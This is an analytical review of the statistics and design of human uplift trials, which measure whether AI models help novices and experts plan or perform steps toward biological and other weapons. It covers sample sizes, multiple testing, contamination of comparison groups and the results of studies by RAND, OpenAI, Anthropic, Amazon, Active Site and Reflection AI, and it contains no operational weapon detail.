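Even if the model helps more people complete one step, many more may not finish the whole project. Suppose half the comparison group gets the plasmid into the cells and 12 per cent of those complete the remaining steps, so 6 per cent of the group finishes. If the model raises the first figure to 65 per cent and changes nothing else, 7.8 per cent finish. A trial with 167 people per group would probably detect the gain at the first step, but detecting the gain in finishing would take about 3,100 per group. Even 7.8 per cent may be too high, because people who got through the first step only with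 the model's help may be less skilled than the rest and more likely to fail later.

Measuring many steps also produces false alarms. If evaluators test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5 per cent level and the model has no effect on any of them, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each one then needs nearly twice as many people as a single test would.

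Intermediate steps are still worth recording because, if hardly anyone finishes, they are the only sign of whether the model got people further. Hong and colleagues' trial found differences in these steps that did not appear in the final outcome. The best compromise is to keep completion as the primary outcome and register in advance how the steps will be analysed. An evaluator who switches to the steps after seeing a disappointing primary result could find uplift in almost any trial.

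### Separate groups or the same people twice

Most trials compare separate groups, one with the model and one without. This is the simplest design because nobody can carry over what they learned from the model. It needs many people, though, because some are far better at the task than others and this variation hides the model's effect.

Testing the same people with and without the model removes much of the variation. Suppose the model raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations, a typical effect size for planning such trials. Separate groups would need about 98 people each, or 196 in all. If each person took part in both conditions and their two scores correlated at 0.5, 49 people would be enough.

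People tested both with and without the model can't forget what they learned the first time. A student who has completed the plasmid exercise with the model no longer needs the model to repeat it, so the second task has to be different but equally hard. Half the participants should start with the model and half without it, since everyone may improve with practice.

Zhang and colleagues used both designs. Ten people without a science background alternated from task to task between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each worked in only one condition. The first design produced hundreds of answers, but they came from only ten people, so they are weak evidence of how another person would do.

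Evaluators also have to decide whether participants start from nothing or from an existing plan. Gupta and colleagues divided participants into three groups. One wrote a plan with only a search engine and revised it with the model on a second day. The other two worked for one day, one with only a search engine and the other with the model. Comparing the first-day plans shows how much the model helps people write a new plan, and comparing the first group's two versions is meant to show how much it helps them improve one they already have.

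But nobody revised a plan without the model, so the second comparison combines the model's help with the benefit of an extra day. If scores rose by 12 points with the model and would have risen by 7 with another day of searching, the model's uplift would be 5 points. A fourth group that revised its plans with only a search engine would have shown how much of the rise came from the extra day.

### What can go wrong, and how it shows

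| Problem | Likely effect on the measured uplift | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden model use in the comparison group | Too low | Device logs, or admissions after the trial |
| AI summaries in search results | Too low | Screen recordings, or test searches on the study's computers |
| Participants use the model badly | Lower than skilled users would get | Chat logs, or a model that scores higher alone than with its users |
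| Low motivation | Too low or too high | Idle time, few attempts, missed sessions |
| Too little time | Too low or too high | People still making progress at the deadline |
| Models change or newer ones replace them | Out of date, or an average over several models | Version records and changes in what the model refuses |

Secret use of the model by the comparison group is a bigger problem than secret use of the drug in a drug trial, where people not given the drug usually can't get it. Suppose the true success rates are 6 per cent without the model and 12 per cent with it, but a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as the assisted group. The comparison group's rate rises to 7.5 per cent, the measured difference falls from 6 percentage points to 4.5, and the trial needs about 678 people per group instead of 353.

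If evaluators know how many people in the control group cheated by using the model, they can estimate the effect of using it by dividing the measured difference in scores by the difference in the share of each group that used it. For example, if everyone in the model group and 25% of the control group used the model, a measured difference of 4.5 points implies an effect of 4.5 / (1 − 0.25) = 6 points. Removing the people who cheated from the analysis could bias the result, because they may be more resourceful than the others.

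Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the study's computers and network. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. People may under-report cheating, so some researchers promise not to penalize anyone who admits it.

Search results still show AI summaries when chatbots are blocked. Hong and colleagues blocked the summaries too, while Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a results tab that doesn't show them, which relies on participants following instructions. With both methods, evaluators should repeat a few test searches during the trial in case the search engine changes.

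Participants who use the model badly make it look weaker than it is. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped with Hong and colleagues' trial, notes that 40 per cent of the assisted group never uploaded a picture, although pictures might have helped the models diagnose failed experiments. A trial meant to anticipate a determined attacker, or users a few years from now, should therefore train participants until they use the model well, or add a group of skilled users. Participants should get little training if the trial is meant to measure what ordinary beginners get from a model today.

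Motivation is hard to reproduce, because a paid volunteer has less reason to persist than someone committed to an attack. A bonus for success would help, but it would also give the comparison group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people on their written tasks by the hour, without a bonus, which gave them little reason to try hard but also, the researchers argued, little reason to cheat.

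Participants know whether they have the model, since there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. People without it may get discouraged and try less hard, which would exaggerate the measured uplift. Evaluators can check for this by comparing working time, attempts and drop-outs between the groups.

A short time limit can hide uplift if nobody finishes, or exaggerate it if only the assisted group finishes in time. Suppose everyone needs 12 hours without the model and 8 with it. In a 10-hour trial, the success rate would be zero without the model and 100 per cent with it, but in a 15-hour trial there would be no difference. Evaluators should therefore record when each person succeeds as well as whether they do. Zhang and colleagues also collected people's best guesses at regular intervals, which can show whether they were still improving when time ran out.

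Models also change faster than researchers can finish a trial. METR counts four leading models released during Hong and colleagues' study. The study's researchers gave participants access to new models from the three companies included as they appeared, which kept the test up to date but meant the result described a changing set of models. Keeping one version throughout would give a clearer answer, but about a model that people may have stopped using by the time the study is published.

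Companies can also change a model without changing its name. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was designing its study. Evaluators must report which version they tested and how often it refused, because the same model may be much more or less helpful under different safeguards.

Trials are hard to speed up. METR says Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. It suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. It also says adding another model is easy once people have enrolled. That is true if everyone in the assisted group can use all the models, but measuring each model's effect separately would require another group for each added model.

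Under METR's proposal, a company might release a model months before a trial finds material uplift. METR accepts this only if the company can still tighten the safeguards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The company could tighten them on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

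## Trials in which people wrote plans or answered questions

The first controlled trials of AI help with biological weapons appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2023. In one, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper. They randomly assigned each team either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues, who summarise the study, report no significant difference in how viable the two groups' plans were (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time.

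The trial found no sign of uplift, but it could reliably have detected only a very large effect. Each team wrote one plan, so the sample size was 15 regardless of how many people took part. A difference would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, even with the teams split as evenly as possible, seven against eight. An effect of that size would put the average assisted team above 93 per cent of the unassisted ones. The trial had only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation.

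OpenAI's early-warning study, from the same year, was larger. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students did tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4, in some cases a research version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI compared the groups on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult people found the task.

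On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points among the biologists and 0.41 among the students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

If half of each group had GPT-4, each comparison was between two groups of 25 people and could reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If the biologists' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of two points, a real gain of 0.88 points would reach ordinary statistical significance about a third of the time, and only about 15 per cent of the time after a correction for five measures. The study therefore couldn't distinguish a modest benefit from none. The biologists' larger gain is consistent with the view that trained people benefit sooner than novices,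 but the difference between the two groups' gains is even less certain than the gains.

Anthropic also found no significant uplift in 2024, when it tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups. With about ten people in each group, that trial could have missed large effects too.

### Novices answering biology questions

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems, and compared those who had models from 2025 with those who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and over 17 per cent with models, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but the 95 per cent interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio.

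The table gives average scores in per cent. A dash marks a score that the text of the paper doesn't give.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 |
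| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | – | 27.8 | – | 10.7 on average, 21.1 for the best |
| One programming task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long virology design task | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. This comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each question on the first three tests in the table, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no models.

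On most tests, the best model scored higher alone than the novices who could use it. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored about half as high as models alone. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that many novices rejected correct answers. People with models were also overconfident, and were right about 45 per cent of the time when they said they were 100 per cent confident.

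Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, where novices with models beat even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found questions from this set and from LAB-Bench posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting answers to Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look up LAB-Bench answers. Some of the human advantage may still have come from web pages instead of conversation with a model.

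Only the 47 people with science backgrounds received a task and a condition at random. The other ten alternated between conditions and chose their next task from a sheet that favoured the sets with the fewest answers. A fixed alternation is predictable, so easier questions are more likely to end up in one condition than they would be under random assignment. The gaps on the virology and pathogen tests are probably too large for this to explain.

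On the long virology task, the most informative exception, novices with only the internet did slightly better than those with models, though the difference was not significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left the models less to contribute, because participants had to read a source rather than find one. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tests may have come from help with finding information. The researchers didn't run the same task without the paper to test this, and they accidentally left part of the instructions out of the version that participants saw.

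The study also reports that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. That figure comes from a language model's reading of their written comments, so someone who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The same reading recorded model refusals for 22 per cent of participants working without models, so it doesn't seem very reliable.

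### Attack plans in four fields

Amazon and Nemesys Insights published a much larger planning trial in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues gave each of the 527 participants a fictional attacker's life story, motives and budget, and a goal in one of the four fields. In three fields the goal was to cause at least 100 casualties, and in the nuclear field it was to obtain and smuggle material. Participants filled in a form stage by stage, writing as the attacker.

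The first day lasted six hours, and the group that returned to revise its plans with the model had four more hours on the second day. The researchers tried to give all three groups a similar mix of experience with chatbots, and they hid the model's real name from participants. In total, participants held 6,829 conversations with the model.

Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Another expert joined if two scores differed by at least three points on a 0-to-10 scale or 30 percentage points on a probability.

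| Panel | Scores for each stage | Scores for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Accuracy (0 to 10), completeness (0 to 10), chance of success | Chance that the weapon is used, chance of mass casualties |
| Operational | Chance that the authorities stop the plot, chance that the non-scientific parts succeed | Chance that the weapon is used, chance of mass casualties |

When experts scored a stage, they assumed that the earlier stages had worked. They also had instructions not to mark down a plan for being brief if its writer could clearly have supplied the detail with more time. This was sensible because a real attacker would have weeks, but experts had to guess what each writer knew.

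The paper reports 67 experts but lists 46 technical and 32 operational ones, a total of 78. The totals match if the same 11 people judged both the radiological and the nuclear plans. The group sizes in the results add up to 531 participants, four more than the stated 527. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is too small to affect the findings.

The table lists the groups in this order: search then model, search only, and model only. The estimated chance of use is for plans written or revised with the model. The figure in brackets is the minimum the study set based on past plots.

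| Field | People in each group | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of use | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45, 47, 45 | 69% | 11% (55%) | No |
| Biological | 45, 45, 49 | 19% | 7% (26%) | No |
| Radiological | 43, 42, 35 | 68% | 23% (7%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45, 44, 46 | 26% | 8% (17%) | No |

The model's instruction counted as expert-level only if it matched that of a teacher with a doctorate. It met this standard almost equally often in the chemical and radiological fields, but only the radiological plans passed the main test. Participants in the chemical field may have ignored good instruction, failed to apply it or found something similar on the web.

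The estimated chance of use is the lower of the two panels' averages. For biological plans, the technical panel's average was 7 per cent and the operational panel's was 25 per cent, just under the minimum of 26. Using the lower figure is reasonable when one panel can see a scientific flaw that the other can't. It also means a field reaches the minimum only if both panels' averages do.

Another criterion was whether the model gave interactive technical instruction. A conversation met it if at least one of the model's replies contained both an instructional word, such as "steps", and a technical one, such as "gram". At least 96 per cent of the assisted plans in every field involved such a conversation. The criterion excludes almost nothing, because a bread recipe would also meet it.

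### How strict the rule for material uplift was

Amazon's rule required a significant gain on the same measure in both new plans and revised ones. Suppose the model helps with both, and each comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain. If the two results are independent, both comparisons will detect it only 64 per cent of the time. If each has a 50 per cent chance, that falls to 25 per cent.

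The gain also had to be at least a tenth of the scale, which creates a similar problem. If the model truly raises scores by exactly ten points out of 100 in both comparisons, each measured gain will fall below ten about half the time. The model would then pass both comparisons about a quarter of the time if they were independent, and somewhat more often in practice because they share some of the first-day plans.

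The correction for multiple tests makes statistical significance harder still to reach. Suppose there were 20 measures and scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. With 45 new plans written with the model and 92 written without it, a gain would have to reach about 11 points to be significant. A true gain of ten points would produce a significant result about 39 per cent of the time.

The rule is lenient in that a model can pass on a single measure at a single stage, so it has many chances, especially if it helps at several stages. But a model that raised scores on that measure by 20 points for new plans and by five for revised ones would still not pass.

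Something similar happened in a chemical study. The model improved the operational side of revised plans by close to the threshold amount, but the study found no technical uplift, so the result was negative. An attacker who already had a chemical plan might still benefit from the operational help.

The rule therefore makes a positive result more convincing than a negative one. If the model had no effect and the two comparisons on a measure were independent, both would be significant by chance about 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The comparison of revised plans gives less protection against a false positive than this suggests, because an extra day of work could also have improved those plans. In the other three fields, the trial is good evidence against a large gain in both kinds of plan, but much weaker evidence that the model gave no dangerous help.

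An evaluator who worries more about missing a danger could count uplift as material when either comparison passes, instead of requiring both. If each comparison has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real gain, this rule would detect it 75 per cent of the time instead of 25. It would also produce more false alarms, which a second trial could check.

### Anthropic's trials with novices and specialists

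Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran for its Claude 4 models in 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people, recruited through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the key steps of each plan against a detailed rubric.

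Gupta and colleagues report uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios compare scores on plans, so a ratio of 2.53 doesn't mean 2.53 times as many people could have acquired a weapon.

With groups this small, the ratio of their average scores is also very uncertain. Suppose nine people without the model averaged 25 points out of 100, nine with it averaged 63, and the standard deviation in each group was 20. The ratio would be about 2.5, but its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1.4 to 4.4. Readers would need the individual scores, or at least each group's average and spread, to judge how precise the ratio is.

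In 2026, Anthropic ran two uplift trials with Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on scenarios for a biological catastrophe. *CB Threat Models* describes the participants in Anthropic's uplift trials as biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. An online summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports that in the virology trial, protocols by people with the model had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for people with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 11.6 for people with only the internet.

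Mythos Preview therefore cut the number of critical failures by almost two-thirds, but a protocol with four of them still doesn't work. The average also doesn't show how many protocols had none. If such errors occurred independently and at random, the share of protocols with none would be e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number of errors:

| Resources | Average critical failures | Protocols with none, if errors are random |
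|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 11.6 | 1 in 109,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.5 | 1 in 665 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 1 in 74 |

On this assumption, reducing the average number of errors by a factor of 2.7 would make a flawless protocol almost 1,500 times as likely, though still rare. Real errors tend to cluster, because a person who misunderstands the method makes several at once while someone else makes none. The true share of flawless protocols could therefore be much higher than in the table, so evaluators should publish that share alongside the average.

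*CB Threat Models* reports that expert graders in the scenario trial judged no plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable. Requiring both makes sense as a test of whether the model created a new danger, since an executable plan that owed little to the model would reflect the biologist's ability more than the model's. But like Amazon's two-condition rule, this one could hide substantial help that fell just short on one condition.

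In June, Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5 still fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the company based its verdict mostly on tests in which people worked with the model and it failed to supply good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. Those failings are harder to score than a missing step, so the verdict depends heavily on the experts who looked for them. The figures of 4.3 and 6.5 don't apply to newer models, including the one in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

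### A trial that compared two models

In November 2026, Reflection AI asked whether Beam, its open-weight model, would add to the danger from models that people could already download. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. None had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none had more than an undergraduate education. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, using only the model. An expert then scored the plans on the 14-item rubric.

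| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85 per cent of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1 points. Reflection AI says its result isn't statistically significant and concludes only that neither model gives novices material uplift.

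No group worked without a model, so the trial couldn't measure uplift directly, but the near-zero scores limit how large it could have been. Nobody can score below zero, so Beam raised the average in this sample by at most 0.4 points, and Kimi K3 by at most 6.6. Nobody can tell whether the person who scored 56 with Kimi K3 did well because of the model or would have done well anyway.

An average from ten people is also a poor guide to rare successes. Even if none of the ten produces a good plan, as many as about one in four people may be able to. Thousands of people may download an open-weight model, so the best plan matters more than the typical one.

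Beam's lower score may be partly due to refusals. Beam refused 64.6 per cent of 398 high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9 per cent. To find out what users would get from the models after removing the refusals, evaluators would have to repeat the trial with versions of both that don't refuse.

### Why the results differ

The trials' results differ partly because they used different models. Trials of 2023 models found no significant uplift, and the clear gains came in later trials. But the later trials also used different tasks, participants and scoring, so comparing them with the earlier ones doesn't show how much the models improved.

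| Trial | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Attack plan, in teams | Internet | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written tasks on five stages | Internet | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Plan to acquire a weapon | Internet | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology questions and programming | Internet | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |
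| Gupta and colleagues | Attack plan in one of four fields | Search engine | Material uplift in one field |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Virology protocol | Internet | 4.3 critical failures instead of 11.6 |
| Reflection AI | Laboratory plan | Another model | Median of zero with both models |

The best evidence about model generations comes from trials that test more than one model on the same task. In the virology trial, people made fewer critical errors with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. That is one comparison between two models from one company, and the summary gives no interval for it. Two models from the same year can also differ, so Amazon's negative result in biology doesn't contradict the gains Anthropic measured with Claude.

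Results depend on whether people answer questions or write plans, because a plan combines many answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices were right about 17 per cent of the time with models and 5 per cent without. If a plan depended on five such independent answers, it would be entirely right about once in 7,000 attempts with models and once in 3.2 million without. Models would make success about 450 times as likely, but a trial with ten or even 500 people would probably see no successes in either group. Beam's results show the same gap between questions and plans. It scored 61 per cent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, about twice the expert reference score of 31, but nine of the ten people who planned with it scored zero.

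The comparison group's resources can also remove or create an effect. Giving everyone the key paper may have erased the models' advantage on the long virology task. Reflection AI compared Beam with another strong model, so the near-zero difference in medians does not measure how much either model adds to a web search. The participants' training is also part of the baseline, since a biologist with a doctorate already has knowledge that a novice would have to get from the model.

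The trials also report different measures, and a ratio can't be checked directly against Amazon's rule, which depends on the gain in points. If pupils' plans for the plasmid exercise averaged 8 points out of 100 without a model and 16 with one, the ratio would be 2, but the 8-point gain would be too small to meet the rule. A rise from 50 to 62 would meet it with a gain of 12 points, although the ratio would be only 1.24.

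Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 can be converted in the same way. If plans were scored out of 100, it would mean a gain of at least ten points whenever the comparison group averaged about 6.5 or more. That gain might still fail Amazon's test of significance because the groups were so small. Anthropic's trial also had no second day on which people revised an earlier plan.

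## Trials in which people did laboratory work

Experts who score a written plan have to guess what would happen if someone carried it out. In a laboratory trial, participants carry out a harmless procedure, and researchers test what they produce. Few such trials exist, and Hong and colleagues note that the public ones before theirs were small pilots or brief.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

In the Los Alamos pilot, five volunteers had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Over three days, they put a plasmid into bacteria, grew the bacteria and made them produce a protein, then collected the cells so that the researchers could test them for the protein. Everyone could try twice.

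| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Researchers found the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The gap in the first row favors the model, but if o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52, Fisher's exact test). The last row is even weaker evidence, because five people succeeded in total and three against two is the smallest gap possible. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more would have been statistically significant.

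Some of the comparison group's recovery at the second attempt may also be due to the experts who helped people when they got stuck.

A study this small is more useful for showing how people work with a model than for measuring how much it helps them. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that o1's answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. Volunteers who tried the earlier version with sound and video found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The researchers argue that uplift studies should aim for this kind of description, and that seeking statistical power makes no sense because people and settings vary too much. They are right that a single yes or no omits a lot of information. But watching someone use a model can't show how they would have done without it, and a comparison group of five is too small to show this reliably.

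Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise choosing a task that hardly anyone in the comparison group can finish. Their own task turned out to be too easy. The next trial used one that was too hard.

### Eight weeks, 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial between June and August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The assisted group had 77 people and the comparison group had 76. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours. Nobody had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, but half came from biological fields and another third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics. Many therefore resembled the novice in OpenAI's threshold, who has a basic technical background.

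The assisted group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The tasks represented the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials that participants could not combine into anything dangerous. Participants began with a warm-up task, measuring small amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling two plasmids (cloning), and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample.

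The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
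| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in keeping cells alive came closest (p = 0.059), and it widened to 80 per cent against 62 per cent among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

The trial gave every participant a working laboratory, so nobody had to buy materials or set up equipment. An attacker would have to do both, so even the participants who finished have not shown that they could do the same work alone. However, an attacker might have more time than the trial's eight weeks.

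### How much 4 of 77 and 5 of 76 can show

Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. The risk ratio is:

(4 / 77) / (5 / 76) = 0.0519 / 0.0658 ≈ 0.79

To get an approximate interval, an evaluator works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.236. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary between repeated trials, is:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.651

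The 95 per cent interval is e^(−0.236 ± 1.96 × 0.651), or about 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 1/4 and the 1/5, so the precision of the ratio depends much more on how many people succeed than on how many take part. If one more person with models had succeeded and one fewer without them, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

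Both intervals include 1, so the trial doesn't show uplift, but they also include 2, so it doesn't rule out a doubling. If the true success rates were 4 per cent without models and 8 per cent with them, a trial of this size would produce on average about three successes in the comparison group and six in the assisted group. The actual numbers were five and four. At the assumed rates, the assisted group would do worse than the comparison group in about one trial in ten.

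The difference in success rates, −1.4 percentage points with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, is more informative. The researchers had planned for a gain of almost 22 points, and experts and superforecasters had predicted 15. The trial is strong evidence against gains that large under its conditions. But both predictions implied a risk ratio of a little over 2, which the trial can't exclude. People who expected models to double a novice's chances may still be right, but they overestimated how many novices would finish, with or without a model.

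### Attempts, speed and intermediate steps

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues looked for signs of smaller benefits. Among people who learned to measure liquids accurately, those with models needed a median of five attempts, compared with eight for those without. For keeping cells alive, the medians were three with models and four without. There was no difference on the other tasks.

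On average, the assisted group also succeeded about six days earlier at keeping cells alive (p = 0.02). This average counts people who never succeeded as if they had taken the whole study, so part of the difference comes from more people in the assisted group succeeding, not from faster work. The researchers also did not correct for making several time comparisons.

Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, such as asking for materials or submitting a sample. At 21 of these steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the assisted group. The exception was the last step of cloning. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception. These counts overstate the evidence because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a group that does better on the early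 steps tends to stay ahead. A statistical analysis that allowed for this put the probability that AI models helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

The result for producing the virus needs extra care in interpretation. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus required for success. With that change, 14 people in the assisted group met the final criterion, but only ten met the intermediate one, which was supposed to be easier. In both groups, 13 per cent of people met the intermediate criterion.

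### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions and updates them with the results. The model estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards one another, and it allows for some people being better at all the tasks. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86 per cent.

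For the core tasks together, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the individual tasks, most of which favoured the assisted group. That is reasonable if AI helps with all the tasks in roughly the same way, but less convincing if it helps people look after cells and misleads them about cloning. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the pooled figure is a good starting point for planning the next trial but weaker evidence than the primary outcome.

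Success at one core task was closely tied to success at the others, so it would be a mistake to multiply the pooled ratio across the three tasks, which would give 2.9 (1.42³). If the tasks had been independent, the success rates in the table imply that about one person in each group would have finished all three, but four people did in one group and five in the other. A few capable people did well at everything, with or without a model. In line with this, people who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to keep their cells alive.

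### Missing skill, poor use or wrong advice

The models in the trial beat experts on written biology tests, so why didn't they help novices more?

One explanation, tied to the older dispute over tacit knowledge, is that the participants lacked manual skill, but it fits the pattern across the tasks badly. It has some support, because both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and a video can show a movement that text can only describe. But experts had expected keeping cells alive to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, and more than half the comparison group managed it. The models also seemed to help with that task. They did worst at cloning, much of which involves reading DNA sequences and choosing materials on a computer.

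Another possibility is that people used the models badly. Some participants barely used them, and many never uploaded a picture. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap in medicine between what models could provide and what users got from them. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to keep their cells alive. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide a benefit. The estimate for heavier use was also very uncertain (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73).

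The models may also have given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues report that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials for cloning. The assisted group asked for materials sooner than the comparison group, but was no quicker to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, the assisted group came to find the models less helpful, while the comparison group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

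### What the notebooks and transcripts showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND tested the last explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants had done, and read their conversations with the models. They began with a part of the cloning task that needs no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method of joining them. This problem has a known answer, so an evaluator can check both the models' advice and what participants did with it.

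Many people in the trial asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original count was based on what people asked for, and 56 of the 60 people with models who asked for materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 then made both plasmids, which suggested that most of the others had failed at the laboratory work. The reanalysis instead counted what each person had used in their last attempt, according to their laboratory notebook.

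| Cloning task, group with models | People |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made both plasmids | 12 |

Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however skilled they were in the laboratory, and the other 17 had a workable plan. Among all the people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41 per cent) succeeded, compared with 12 of 56 (21 per cent) under the original count.

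Rodriguez and colleagues call 41 per cent the highest possible bench success rate, since the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench. It is also an imprecise estimate of what other novices would achieve, with a 95 per cent interval from about 26 to 59 per cent.

A notebook records what a participant used, which may differ from what the model recommended. The participant might have ignored good advice or left out information the model needed. The transcripts help show what went wrong, and the reanalysis found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. It also found that models from mid-2025 answered badly written questions much less well than those from 2026. Poor use and wrong advice are therefore partly the same problem, because a better model can answer a badly written question correctly.

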